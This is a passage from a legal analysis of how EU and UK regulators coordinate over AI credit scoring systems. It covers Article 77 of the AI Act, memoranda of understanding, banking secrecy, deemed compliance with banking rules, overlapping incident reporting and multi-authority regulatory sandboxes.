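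The new route helps the equality body most when a vendor built the system, because the bank may not have the technical documentation and national law may give the equality body no power over a software company. The supervisor can also explain what the documents mean. But the equality body now depends on how quickly the supervisor acts, as Article 77 sets no deadline in days and does not say who settles disagreements over access. A body that can question the bank under national law should keep using that power when time is short.

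The European Parliament and Council also widened the right under Article 77. It now covers "information" as well as documents, and it no longer applies only to the high-risk systems in Annex III. The second change will probably matter less, because the Act requires few documents for other systems. Even for credit scoring, which is in Annex III, authorities can obtain little under Article 77 before December 2027, when the duty to draw up technical documentation begins.

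If the documents don't show whether the system discriminates, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. The authority must do so within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely. Few equality bodies employ people who can test a credit model, so a test organised by the authority may be more useful to them than the documents, but someone must still supply data on applicants' ethnic origin. Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority that identifies a risk to fundamental rights must inform the bodies concerned and cooperate with them without waiting for a request.

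The new paragraph 1b requires authorities to assist each other, including by exchanging information where this is necessary to enforce the AI Act or the other EU law involved. Data protection authorities also benefit, since they enforce a fundamental right. The financial supervisor therefore has an explicit legal basis for sharing what it learns in its AI Act role.

The position is less clear where the AI Office supervises the vendor and would presumably receive the equality body's request. Article 75a(8) allows the use of information that the AI Office collects with its investigative powers "only for the purpose of this Regulation". Handing over a file under Article 77 arguably serves that purpose. Using the file to prove a breach of discrimination law is harder to fit within those words, and the company would have good reason to object.

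Article 70(8) of the AI Act contains a limited duty to consult. National authorities may give guidance and advice on the Act, especially to smaller companies. When the advice concerns an AI system in an area that other EU law covers, they must consult the authorities responsible for that law, "as appropriate". If the Bundesnetzagentur wanted to publish advice on human oversight of credit scoring, it would have to consider consulting BaFin and the data protection authorities. The duty does not apply to investigations or fines, and an authority that asks for an opinion does not have to follow it.

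### A British memorandum, clause by clause

Statutes rarely specify which authority should contact which when a case begins. Authorities often settle this in a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement on how they will share information and divide cases. The FCA's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Information Commissioner and the Financial Conduct Authority*, signed on 18 February 2019, is one such agreement between the UK's financial conduct supervisor and its data protection regulator.

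| Subject | What the regulators agreed | Effect on the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Cooperation across their functions, including policy, guidance and innovation work | Covers credit scoring, though no clause deals with AI |
| Information | Each alerts the other to possible breaches, at its own discretion; a request must explain why the information would help | The FCA can report a suspected data breach but need not |
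| Case allocation | They try to have "the most appropriate body or bodies" lead | Either or both may investigate the bank |
| Confidentiality | Each consults the other before using its material in enforcement | The FCA gets a warning before its evidence appears in a data protection case |
| Disputes | Issues go to a named contact in each organisation | Nobody decides if the contacts disagree |
| Legal force | A "statement of intent" without binding obligations | The bank cannot sue to enforce it |

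The clauses on case allocation are the most detailed. One regulator can refer a matter to the other, stating what action it wants and which powers it thinks the other could use. If the other declines, it explains why "where possible". When both decide to investigate, they usually do so in parallel, though they consider whether one should go first. A regulator that acts alone keeps the other informed, and each tries to give the other at least 24 hours' notice of a public announcement.

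HSF Kramer's *ICO and FCA announce new Memorandum of Understanding* (2019) welcomed the cooperation but pointed out that firms could still face two investigations and two sets of serious penalties. The criticism is fair, but the regulators never promised a single investigation. The practical benefit for the bank is more modest, in that the two regulators are less likely to surprise each other or ask for the same interviews at the same time.

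Some of the drafting is loose. Under one paragraph on confidentiality, a regulator must consult the other before passing the other's information to a third party, but under another it only has to notify it. If the agreement were binding, a court might have to choose between the two paragraphs. Because it isn't, the choice is left to the two contacts, who also have to look for and reduce difficulties in the working relationship. The regulators review the arrangement every two years.

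Legislation can give a memorandum a firmer basis. The FCA and Bank of England's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) covers the critical technology suppliers that UK financial regulators supervise jointly. The regulators laid it before Parliament under the Financial Services and Markets Act, so its members can check what the regulators promised.

In Germany, section 50f of the competition act lets competition authorities, network regulators, data protection commissioners and certain consumer protection authorities exchange information, whatever procedure they are using. They may share personal data and trade secrets as far as their tasks require, and may use them in their own proceedings. Unlike the British memorandum, the section changes what the authorities can lawfully do. It permits sharing but does not require it. Because it belongs to competition law, it is a doubtful basis for sharing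 information in a lending case that involves no competition authority.

### How professional secrecy limits sharing

UK law limits what the British regulators can agree to share. FCA staff commit a crime if they disclose confidential information about a firm without consent or legal permission. The memorandum lists the permissions, which are uneven. Section 131 of the Data Protection Act 2018 lifts other legal restrictions when the Information Commissioner needs the information for her work. When the Commissioner discloses information to the FCA, section 132 requires her to have lawful authority, for example because disclosure is necessary in the public interest. She also considers whether the FCA could reasonably do its job without the material.

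Under the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, banking supervisors' staff may generally pass on what they learn about a bank only in summary form, so that nobody can identify the bank. The exceptions cover criminal cases and exchanges with listed bodies, mainly other financial authorities, auditors and those who deal with failed banks. The list does not name data protection authorities or equality bodies.

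A financial supervisor that also enforces the AI Act holds information under two sets of rules. It can give an equality body a bias test that a bank produced for the Act, but not a confidential letter about the bank's weak risk controls, which it holds under banking rules. It is sometimes hard to tell which rules apply, because the Act requires financial institutions to keep their technical documentation as part of their records under financial services law. The equality body could claim such a document under Article 77, while the supervisor's lawyers might worry that sharing it would breach banking secrecy.

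In 2018 the CJEU narrowed what counts as secret. An investor who had lost money in a fraudulent investment firm had asked BaFin for its file on the firm. The court ruled that information held by a supervisor is confidential only if it is not public and disclosing it would be likely to harm the person or firm that supplied it, a third party or the supervision. The case concerned securities law, but the reasoning would help a banking supervisor that wanted to share more.

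For a data protection authority, secrecy mostly causes delay, because the authority can demand the same information from the bank under the GDPR. An equality body with weak national powers might never get the evidence. Companies also have an interest in secrecy, and a bank that fears its supervisor will forward every admission may become less candid. AZOP's *DMA and GDPR* notes that the EDPB has called for a legal basis for sharing information across regulators. The European Central Bank wanted a similar basis for its exchanges with market surveillance authorities.

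### Forums where regulators meet

Two regulators can coordinate through a memorandum, but problems that concern four or five need a wider discussion. The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum began in July 2020 in response to the difficulty of regulating online platforms. According to Global Relay's *ICO and FCA cooperate on data protection and financial regulation*, the FCA joined as an observer and became a full member in April 2021. The other members are the Information Commissioner's Office, the Competition and Markets Authority and the communications regulator, Ofcom.

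The forum has a chief executive and a small central team, which its members fund. It publishes a yearly work plan and has produced joint papers on the benefits and harms of algorithms and how to audit them. It also ran an advice service for innovators. It has no powers over its members and makes no decisions about individual companies.

The forum's membership reflects its origins in platform regulation and suits the loan case badly, because neither the Prudential Regulation Authority nor the Equality and Human Rights Commission is a member. The forum can discuss whether a scoring system treats customers fairly and uses their data lawfully, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, takes part only if the members involve it.

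In December 2021, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee recommended giving the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum a statutory basis and the power to resolve conflicts by directing its members. The government kept the forum voluntary. The proposal would have answered the objection that the forum cannot settle conflicts, but it would also have let a group of regulators instruct one that Parliament had made independent.

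In October 2021, the Dutch competition and consumer authority, data protection authority, financial conduct supervisor and media authority founded a platform for digital regulators that closely resembles the British forum. It too brings conduct supervision and data protection together but began without the central bank, which supervises banks' soundness, or the equality body.

At EU level, the AI Act created the AI Board, with a representative from each member state. At its tenth meeting, on 18 November, countries compared their experience with sandboxes, market surveillance and banned practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). Members also endorsed new rules for electing a chair for two years. The board can help Spanish and German authorities interpret the AI Act the same way. It is less useful for resolving conflicts between the Act and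 banking or equality law, because its members meet to apply only the Act.

### Joint guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR

Regulators can also agree on an interpretation before any case arises. The European Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on the AI Act and data protection law. In October 2025, they published draft joint guidelines on the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms' conduct towards other businesses and users. Bloomberg Law's *EU Issues Guidance on Privacy and Digital Laws, Opens Comments* (2025) reports that these were the first guidelines the two bodies had prepared together. Under the procedure for these guidelines, described in the EDPB's *109th Plenary meeting*, the public comments on a draft, then the two bodies write the final text jointly and each adopts it.

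The date for the AI guidelines has moved several times. In October 2025, *AI developers, users to see guidelines on EU AI Act interplay* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned guidance on the AI Act and other EU laws for around the third quarter of 2026. A month later, Wiewiórowski of the EDPS expected the joint guidelines early in 2026, according to *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year* (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025). By January 2026, the EDPB and EDPS were promising them for "later this year". In March, an EU official said the drafters would not wait for the amendments to the AI Act, according to *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

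There was still no sign of a published draft in early December. Pliauškaitė's *Notes from the IAPP Europe* reviews November's new EU digital policy initiatives without mentioning one. Since a public consultation should come before the final version, adoption by the end of the year looks unlikely.

Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, gave the best account of the guidelines' content at a conference in Dublin. *A view from Brussels* (Roccia, 2026) reports that the guidelines will cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. Pažereckaitė said that meeting the AI Act's transparency requirements can help a company meet some of the GDPR's accountability requirements. The guidelines could also confirm that one document may contain both a data protection impact assessment and a fundamental rights impact assessment.

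Bias detection will be the hardest part to agree on, even though the EDPB recognises that it matters. A worked example of a "strictly necessary" test for ethnic bias would help the bank more than another statement that the two laws are compatible, because it would show the bank, before either authority opens a case, how much data both accept.

Even good guidelines would leave gaps, because they will not bind the courts and the bodies writing them do not enforce banking or discrimination law. BaFin or the Banca d'Italia could follow the guidelines when enforcing the AI Act and still ask for something different as a financial supervisor.

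### Whether tools that bind nobody achieve anything

Memoranda of understanding and regulator forums are not binding, but the coordination required by the Meta judgment and Article 77 is. If an authority ignores a duty to consult, the company can challenge its decision in court on that ground. The duty is therefore easier to enforce than it looks, though mostly for companies, because an applicant who wants two authorities to talk to each other has no comparable way to make them do so.

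The Facebook case is also the clearest evidence that consultation can work. The Bundeskartellamt told the CJEU that it had contacted the German federal, Hamburg and Irish data protection authorities, and that none of them objected or was investigating similar facts. In October 2024, it closed the case after Meta had given users more control over how it combines their data and had withdrawn its appeal. However, the Bundeskartellamt made those contacts before the CJEU spelled out the duty to consult, so the judgment did not prompt them. The case also took more than five years to close after the original order.

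The evidence on memoranda and forums consists mainly of documents and meetings. The FCA and the Information Commissioner promised to review their agreement, but not to publish how often one alerted the other, how many referrals the other accepted, or how often one waited for the other to finish. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the memorandum changed how the regulators treated banks or only recorded what officials already did. The British forum's papers on algorithms may have given its members a common vocabulary, but it is hard to identify a decision that the papers changed.

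Authorities still see a need for more cooperation. The EDPB (2026) received 33 contributions to the consultation on the Digital Services Act guidelines. Four came from public authorities, which wanted legal certainty, practical cooperation and no conflicting enforcement. This is a small sample, but public authorities are the bodies that would have to cooperate.

A data protection authority could accept a duty to answer another regulator by a fixed date. The GDPR already gives data protection authorities four weeks to object to each other's draft decisions, and a similar limit for answering a financial supervisor's question would replace the "reasonable time" that the CJEU left undefined. Making every memorandum binding would be a poor remedy, because a data protection authority cannot promise to accept another body's view of a case without giving up the independence that EU law requires.

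## Letting compliance with one law count under another

Legislators can decide that work a firm does under one law also counts under another, even though authorities can't promise to accept each other's conclusions. A bank's existing controls could then satisfy part of the AI Act without anyone having to pick a lead authority. The Act already contains several such rules for financial institutions. Under them, a bank doesn't need a second set of procedures, but it still has most of the duties that protect applicants it refuses.

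### Three ways to count the same work

Substitution, the approach that goes furthest, means that one law replaces another on some point, or that compliance with one counts as compliance with the other, which lawyers call deemed compliance. For example, a bank that reports a major technology failure under DORA does not have to report it again under NIS 2.

Integration saves less work, because the firm still has both duties and can only use one procedure to meet them. The European Commission's *Article 9*, part of an online edition of the amended AI Act, allows this for risk management. A bank that already manages risks under other EU law can build the Act's steps into its existing procedures, but it still has to carry out every step. That includes identifying risks to applicants' fundamental rights, which a file on credit losses would not normally cover.

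A presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the Commission requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one, the authority must presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers, unless the authority shows with evidence that it does not. Article 42 of the AI Act adds a presumption that needs no standard. If a provider trained and tested a system on data from a particular setting, the authority must presume that the data suit that setting. A lender that trained and tested its system on Spanish loan data could rely on this in Spain but not in Poland.

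The method determines what the market surveillance authority can still check. If compliance with another law fully substitutes for a requirement, the authority has nothing left to check on that requirement. If the requirements are integrated, it still checks everything, but in a single file. If compliance is only presumed, the authority has to find any fault itself.

### What the European Banking Authority found

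According to A&O Shearman's *EBA letter on outcome of EBA's EU AI Act mapping exercise* (2025), the EBA set up a workstream in January 2025 to compare the AI Act's high-risk requirements with EU banking and payments law, focusing on creditworthiness and credit scoring. A&O Shearman's *EBA factsheet on implications of EU AI Act* (2025) lists the Capital Requirements Regulation, the directives on consumer and mortgage credit and the Payment Services Directive among the laws the EBA examined.

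For each duty, the EBA looked for banking provisions on the same subject and used a four-step scale to grade how well they aligned. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* gives the example of deployers' duties under the AI Act to monitor high-risk systems, keep logs and report incidents. The EBA found that these complement existing duties to manage risks under the Capital Requirements Directive, keep records under the capital and payments rules, and report major technology incidents under DORA.

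The EBA found no significant contradictions. Its annex sorts the duties into three groups:

- four have full or partial derogations, which release a bank from all or part of the duty;
- five can be integrated with banking rules;
- five have no relief, although banking rules address the same subjects. These are transparency to deployers, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, data governance, and AI literacy.

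The table shows what the Act itself provides for the duties that matter most to a bank's scoring system.

| Duty | Article | What the bank can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management by the provider | 17(4) | Banking governance rules replace 10 of the 13 elements |
| Monitoring by the deployer | 26(5) | Banking governance rules replace the monitoring duty |
| Reports of serious incidents | 73(9) | Only breaches of fundamental rights need a report |
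| Risk management | 9(10) | The bank can combine it with existing procedures |
| Monitoring by the provider after release | 72(4) | The bank can integrate it if protection is equivalent |
| Technical documentation and logs | 18(3), 19(2), 26(6) | The bank keeps them with its financial records |
| Data governance | 10 | No relief through banking law |
| Transparency to deployers | 13 | No relief through banking law |
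| Human oversight | 14, 26(2) | No relief through banking law |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 15 | No relief through banking law |
| AI literacy | 4 | No relief through banking law |

Most of the relief concerns procedures and records, while the duties without relief mainly concern the system itself and the people who use it. This division is sensible because a bank's rules on internal responsibilities apply to any model it runs, but whether a loan officer can interpret a particular score depends on the system that produced it. The legislators also meant the relief to be narrow. Recital 158, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to "limited derogations" to avoid overlaps in quality management and monitoring.

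The EBA's result is compatible with the European Central Bank's warning that the requirements themselves can conflict, though the two seem to clash. The EBA compared legal texts, and no article of the AI Act requires a bank to do what banking law forbids. The ECB was concerned with conflicts that arise when two authorities apply those texts to one model, which a comparison of texts can't rule out. For example, removing postcodes can make a scoring system fairer but its estimates of default less accurate.

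Two later changes have also made the mapping out of date. A&O Shearman list the Consumer Credit Directive of 2008 among the laws the EBA examined, but the 2023 directive replaced it on 20 November 2026. Since then, applicants have had a right to human intervention, which brings consumer credit law closer to the AI Act on human oversight. The European Parliament and Council also lightened the AI literacy duty. Firms must now take measures to support AI literacy among staff, rather than ensure a sufficient level of it, and need not guarantee any particular level.

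### Quality management, where banking rules mostly suffice

If the bank builds its own scoring system, it is a provider and needs a quality management system, meaning documented policies for designing, testing and maintaining the AI. The European Commission's *Article 17* lists 13 elements, including procedures for testing, data management and record-keeping, and a clear division of responsibility among staff.

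A bank meets ten of the AI Act's thirteen quality management requirements by complying with EU financial law's internal governance rules. The Capital Requirements Directive already requires clear lines of responsibility, effective processes for managing risk and adequate internal controls. If the bank has a validation team that tests models before release, and auditors who check that team's work, it does not need a separate AI quality manual describing the same people.

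The exceptions are risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting, each of which has its own, weaker relief. The bank can combine the Act's risk management with its existing process, as described above. The European Commission's *Article 72* also allows it to integrate the monitoring of its scoring system into existing arrangements, if this gives an equivalent level of protection. The bank must still report incidents in some cases.

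Article 17(4) also leaves some doubt about the ten elements, because it adds that harmonised standards "shall be taken into account". An authority might ask why the bank's governance omits something in the AI standard, such as a procedure for labelling data. The bank could answer that compliance with banking rules satisfies the Act and that those rules do not mention labelling. The wording favours the bank, but ignoring the standard altogether would be unwise.

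Deemed compliance also links the work of two supervisors. At the largest banks, the ECB judges whether internal governance is adequate, while a national authority enforces the AI Act. If the ECB found that a bank's governance fell short, the bank might lose the benefit of Article 17(4) and so breach the AI Act too. The national authority would need to know what the ECB had found, but the ECB said it lacked an explicit legal basis for sharing this information.

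The relief applies to providers that are financial institutions. A software company that sells scoring systems to banks needs all 13 elements, even if those banks are well governed, but it can scale the elements to its size. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a bank that buys the system is treated as meeting its duty as a deployer to monitor it if the bank follows the governance rules of financial law.

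The scope of "monitoring" is less clear. If the system presents a risk, the same subparagraph requires the deployer to warn the vendor and the authority and to stop using the system. Read literally, the relief covers only the monitoring, so the bank must still give the warning and suspend the system. That reading is safer for applicants and probably right, since otherwise a bank could keep using a system it knew was dangerous.

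### Human oversight, where they don't

Banks already have rules on human oversight of models. The Capital Requirements Regulation requires a bank that uses internal models to calculate its capital requirements to add human judgement and oversight, so that errors are found and limited. The bank must also document when staff may override a model and who approves the override. The EBA's 2020 guidelines on loan origination call for overrides and escalation procedures in automated lending.

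None of this counts as compliance with the AI Act, which has a different purpose. Oversight under the Act should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can do the following, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
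- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

The deployer, for its part, must assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Suppose an AI system refuses a loan and shows the loan officer a score of 412 and a red light. She can reverse the refusal if she records a reason and her manager agrees, and the bank counts reversals each month. This procedure may well satisfy a prudential supervisor. But if nobody has told her that the system is unreliable for people who recently moved to the country, she doesn't understand its limits. If she has two minutes per file, she is likely to follow the red light. The market surveillance authority could therefore find the oversight inadequate even though the override procedure works as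 the bank intended.

A bank's supervisors may disagree about how often staff should reverse a credit model's score. Frequent reversals make it harder to tell how well the model predicts default, so a prudential supervisor has reason to want few of them. An authority enforcing the AI Act might see a very low number as a sign that staff always follow the model. The bank can satisfy both by recording why staff made each reversal, but it can't use one supervisor's approval as proof of compliance for the other.

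Much of the work can still serve both purposes. The bank could add an explanation of the main factors to the officer's screen, train her on the system's known weaknesses and give her more time for borderline cases. The same record of her decision would serve for both the override file and compliance with the AI Act. It could also help the bank show, after the SCHUFA judgment, that a person actually made the decision.

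### One malfunction and three reports

Incident reporting is a harder test of these rules, because a bank has to comply with all of them within days. Suppose that in 2028 the bank puts its own new scoring system into service, and a faulty update mixes up applicants with similar names. The error mostly affects people with a few common Vietnamese surnames, who are refused because of each other's debts. Some refusal letters mention a stranger's loans. The bank discovers the fault at 9 a.m. on a Monday and closes online lending for a day.

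| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Financial supervisor | First notice within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and by 9 a.m. on Tuesday; an update within 72 hours of that notice; a final report within a month of the update |
| GDPR | Data protection authority | 72 hours, so 9 a.m. on Thursday |
| AI Act | Market surveillance authority, normally the financial supervisor | 15 days at most; two days if the infringement is widespread |

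DORA requires a report only for major incidents, which include malicious intrusions and failures of critical services that cross at least two thresholds, such as more than two hours of downtime and costs above €100,000. The GDPR requires a report because the letters disclosed personal data to the wrong people. It also requires the bank to tell the people whose debts it disclosed if the risk to them is high, and DORA requires the bank to inform customers whose financial interests are affected.

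Under the AI Act, the bank must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's *Article 73* treats 15 days as the maximum and allows an incomplete first report. The two-day limit applies to a "widespread infringement", which broadly means one that harms people in several EU countries. If the bank ran the system from Paris for its Belgian and Spanish branches too, it would probably have until Wednesday.

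Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* defines serious incidents by four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. If a provider already has equivalent reporting duties under EU law, Article 73(9) requires it to report only the breaches of fundamental rights. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* describes this as a simplified regime, under which firms report other incidents through their sector's own rules.

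The waiver does little for credit scoring, because it covers incidents that scoring systems rarely cause, such as deaths or damage to power stations. Firms must still report the kind of incident these systems are most likely to cause. Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals and privacy violations as examples that financial firms must still report. The confusion of Vietnamese names could be both. Banks may dispute how the guidance classifies particular cases. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe, a banking lobby, rejected the guidance's examples of incidents and malfunctions in its consultation response (AFME (2025)).

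The AI Act report is worth keeping even though it overlaps with the others, because a market surveillance authority that learns of a breach of fundamental rights must inform the fundamental rights authorities, including the equality body. DORA has no such rule. If legislators waived the AI Act report entirely, the equality body might never hear that the bank had refused hundreds of people because of their surnames.

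The authority must also take appropriate measures within seven days of the notification. Article 73 could delay repairs. DORA pushes the bank to restore its services quickly, but Article 73 requires it to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system and could hide the cause. The bank should therefore save a copy of the faulty version and send a short notice before its engineers change the system.

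If the bank had licensed the system from a vendor, it would have to tell the vendor first and then the market surveillance authority. The vendor's deadline can begin before the vendor knows about the fault, because the 15 days under Article 73 run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. A vendor should therefore require its customers to report faults within a day or so. The vendor would also have to check whether it has equivalent reporting duties, since the waiver a bank gets through its DORA duties doesn't cover its supplier.

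In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single EU portal for incident reports, run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A firm would file once, and the portal would send the information to the right authorities. The proposal would also extend the GDPR deadline for reporting breaches to 96 hours and apply it only to high-risk breaches. It is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which contains no such portal. The proposal gives ENISA time to build the portal after adoption, so banks must still file separately.

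The portal would cover reports under DORA and the GDPR but, as proposed, not those under Article 73 of the AI Act, so the bank in the example would have to report in two places. A common form would save some typing, but the bank would still have to decide under each law whether the incident was serious enough to report, and each authority would open its own file.

### New equivalence rules for products

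In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council took deemed compliance further for regulated products. A new Article 2(13) of the AI Act tells the Commission to limit specific duties where product law already gives equal or better protection. The duties it can limit include risk management, data governance, human oversight and quality management. The procedure has four steps:

1. The Commission identifies a requirement in a law listed in Section A of Annex I, such as the one on medical devices, that protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the AI Act's.
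2. It checks that limiting the AI Act's duty would not reduce the overall level of protection.
3. By 2 August 2027, it adopts delegated acts, which are detailed rules made under powers from the legislators. These name the systems and duties and set the conditions.
4. The Parliament or the Council can object within three months, or six if either of them extends the period.

An act that the Commission adopted on the last day could therefore remain open to objection until February 2028. Manufacturers would then have about six months before the high-risk duties for products begin.

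The Commission will have to examine what each product law protects. Suppose a medical device detects skin cancer less reliably on dark skin. Medical device law requires clinical evidence that the device works, but an average result can hide this gap. To treat the two laws as equivalent on data governance, the Commission would need to show that medical device law also requires manufacturers to test for such gaps.

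These delegated acts can't help with credit scoring, because Article 2(13) covers only AI in regulated products. The EBA has already compared the AI Act with banking law duty by duty, but the Commission has no power to relieve banks of any duties on the basis of that comparison. The new guidelines on avoiding duplication, due by 1 August 2027, also deal with product law. The EU would have to amend the Act again to let banks' compliance with their rules on human oversight count under it.

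For machinery, legislators instead moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so most of the Act no longer applies directly to AI in machines. The Commission must add corresponding health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including ones on quality management and incident reporting, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A manufacturer of factory robots will then deal mainly with that regulation.

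The transfer is simpler than deemed compliance because nobody has to decide, duty by duty, whether two laws match. Its success depends on the rules the Commission writes. They must provide protection "consistent with" the AI Act, but they will take the form of health and safety requirements. Such requirements suit a robot arm that might hit someone, but they would suit lending badly because the main danger to applicants is unfair treatment. Until machinery has its own standards for AI, machines that meet the AI Act's standards benefit from a presumption of conformity.

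One of the July changes could help a vendor of scoring software. Under a new paragraph in Article 42, a high-risk system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and the legislators repeated it to make it more visible. A bank that builds a system only for its own use would probably not benefit, because it doesn't place a product on the market. The rule also doesn't cover the AI Act's accuracy requirements, which are in the same article as its cybersecurity requirements.

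### A sound model can still be unfair

The main objection to these rules is that two laws can use similar words for different aims. Hogan Lovells points out that although the EBA found no significant contradictions, a bank that satisfies its prudential supervisor does not automatically comply with the AI Act.

Suppose 9,000 people from a majority group and 1,000 from a minority apply for a loan. In the majority, 8,000 would repay, and the bank's system wrongly refuses 400 of them, or 5%. In the minority, 800 would repay, and it wrongly refuses 320 of them, or 40%. The bank lends to 8,500 people in all, and 420 of them default, so a predicted default rate of about 5% would be correct.

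A prudential supervisor that compares predicted with actual defaults would find nothing wrong. The 720 people who would have repaid never got a loan, so their repayments don't appear in the data. Yet a reliable applicant from the minority was eight times as likely to be refused as one from the majority.

The objection is weaker against the rule on quality management. Article 17(4) allows the bank's procedures to count, but the bank must still look for bias in its data under Article 10, which is a separate requirement. Banking law also covers more than solvency. Under the EBA's loan guidelines, for example, lenders should have procedures that detect and prevent bias in automated models.

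It has more force where a bank buys its system. Under Article 26(5), following its ordinary governance rules counts as meeting the bank's duty to monitor how the system performs in use. If the bank tracks defaults but not refusals by group under those rules, it can meet that duty without noticing the problem in the example. The bank must still follow the vendor's instructions for use, which could require it to compare refusal rates, but a vendor has little reason to give its customers extra work.

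Colorado's AI law, as signed in 2024, dealt with this problem more directly by treating a bank as fully compliant if a state or federal prudential regulator examined it under published rules on high-risk AI. Those rules had to be at least substantially equivalent to the state's own requirements, and they had to make the bank regularly audit its AI for compliance with anti-discrimination law and reduce any discrimination it found.

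Colorado's legislators have since reopened the law and postponed its start, so the original clause is useful as a drafting model but doesn't show how such a rule works in practice. It might have helped few banks, because the 2011 federal guidance on model risk concentrated on whether models were accurate and well controlled, and did not clearly require audits for discrimination. South Korea's AI Basic Act has a simpler rule. A firm counts as having met the duties on high-impact AI if it has taken equivalent measures under other laws specified by decree.

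The EU could add a condition like Colorado's to Article 26(5), so that a bank's own monitoring would count only if it compared how the system treats different groups of applicants. The bank would then need data on those groups, which Article 4a already allows deployers to process where strictly necessary to detect bias.

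## Regulatory sandboxes run with several authorities

In a regulatory sandbox, authorities examine an AI system before its launch, while the firm can still change it. A bank could learn at this stage that its data protection authority objects to something its financial supervisor encouraged. The bank gets this early warning and protection from fines only if both authorities take part.

### From application to exit report

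Suppose a bank licenses a large language model and builds it into a new scoring system that reads applicants' account statements. The main steps are in Article 57 of the AI Act, reproduced as amended in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), a draft that the Commission put out for comment, adds detail:

1. **Application.** A provider applies, alone or with a deployer. Its system must not yet be on the market or in service, unless the provider is about to modify it substantially. The authority considers how difficult the legal questions are, what regulators could learn, the public interest, how mature and viable the project is, and how innovative. It must answer within three months.
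2. **Plan.** The provider and the authority agree on a sandbox plan. It sets an end date, the activities, the legal requirements they will examine and the safeguards, and records whether the system processes personal data.
3. **Supervised testing.** The provider develops and tests the system while the authority advises on risks and how to reduce them. The plan can include tests on real applicants. The authority can suspend the work if the provider can't effectively reduce a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.
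4. **Exit.** The authority writes a report on the activities, the results and the lessons. If the provider asks, it also gives written proof of what the provider successfully completed.

Sandbox participation has no fixed maximum length. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*, the period must suit the project's complexity and scale, and the authority can extend it. Small and medium-sized firms take part free of charge, apart from exceptional costs. The draft lets authorities charge larger companies a fee in proportion to their costs, so most banks should expect to pay. A bank with a conventional scoring model may not get in, because the authority looks for novelty in the technology or its application.

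The exit report carries less legal weight than a certificate. Market surveillance authorities must take it "positively into account", which should speed up the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. But according to a recital in the European Commission's draft, leaving a sandbox creates no presumption of conformity and does not count as approval to launch. The authority therefore doesn't carry the burden of proof, whereas it would if the system followed a harmonised standard.

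For credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so there is no outside certifier whose review the sandbox exit report could speed up. The bank would mostly use the report later, to explain its design choices if the market surveillance authority asked about them. Article 58 requires sandbox participation to carry the same legal effects across the EU, so a Polish authority should give a Spanish exit report the same weight as a Polish one.

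The authority that runs the sandbox may not be the one that supervises the bank afterwards. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur is responsible for the national sandbox, while BaFin enforces the AI Act for banks' credit scoring. BaFin would have to count the exit report in the bank's favour but could still reach a different conclusion.

### How the other authorities take part

Under Article 57(10), the authority running the sandbox must involve any other authority whose remit covers part of the system, including the data protection authority if the system processes personal data. Each authority supervises the aspects that fall within its own powers. Account statements can reveal an applicant's religion or union membership, so both the data protection authority and the conduct supervisor should be involved from the start.

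This duty is firmer than the duty to consult before giving advice on the Act, but the word "associated" weakens it. Article 57 doesn't specify whether an associated authority attends every meeting, approves the plan or merely receives a copy.

In July, the European Parliament and Council tried to clarify cooperation by telling the Commission to include governance rules in its implementing act, covering the role of data protection authorities and coordination at national and EU level. They also changed "national" data protection authorities to "competent" ones in Article 57(10). Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57 AI Regulatory Sandboxes* reproduces the earlier wording. The change is small but could matter to banks with foreign branches. If a bank that runs its scoring from Paris joined a Spanish sandbox, the new wording would more naturally include the French authority, which leads on the bank's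 cross-border processing.

The equality body is less certain to be included. Article 57(10) covers authorities with a "supervisory remit", and some equality bodies advise complainants and go to court but have no supervisory role. Recital 139 mentions cooperation with those who supervise fundamental rights, but only "where appropriate". A country could therefore test a credit scoring system for bias without inviting the body that knows most about discrimination. Leaving it out would be a mistake, since it can still challenge the system after launch.

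The EDPS had pointed out similar gaps in March, before these amendments. Its *Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Regulation* (2026) note that the AI Act gives no explicit guidance on when the authority running a sandbox should consult others about risks to fundamental rights, even though that authority can suspend a project because of them. The EDPS wanted the rules to clarify the need for consultation and mutual assistance.

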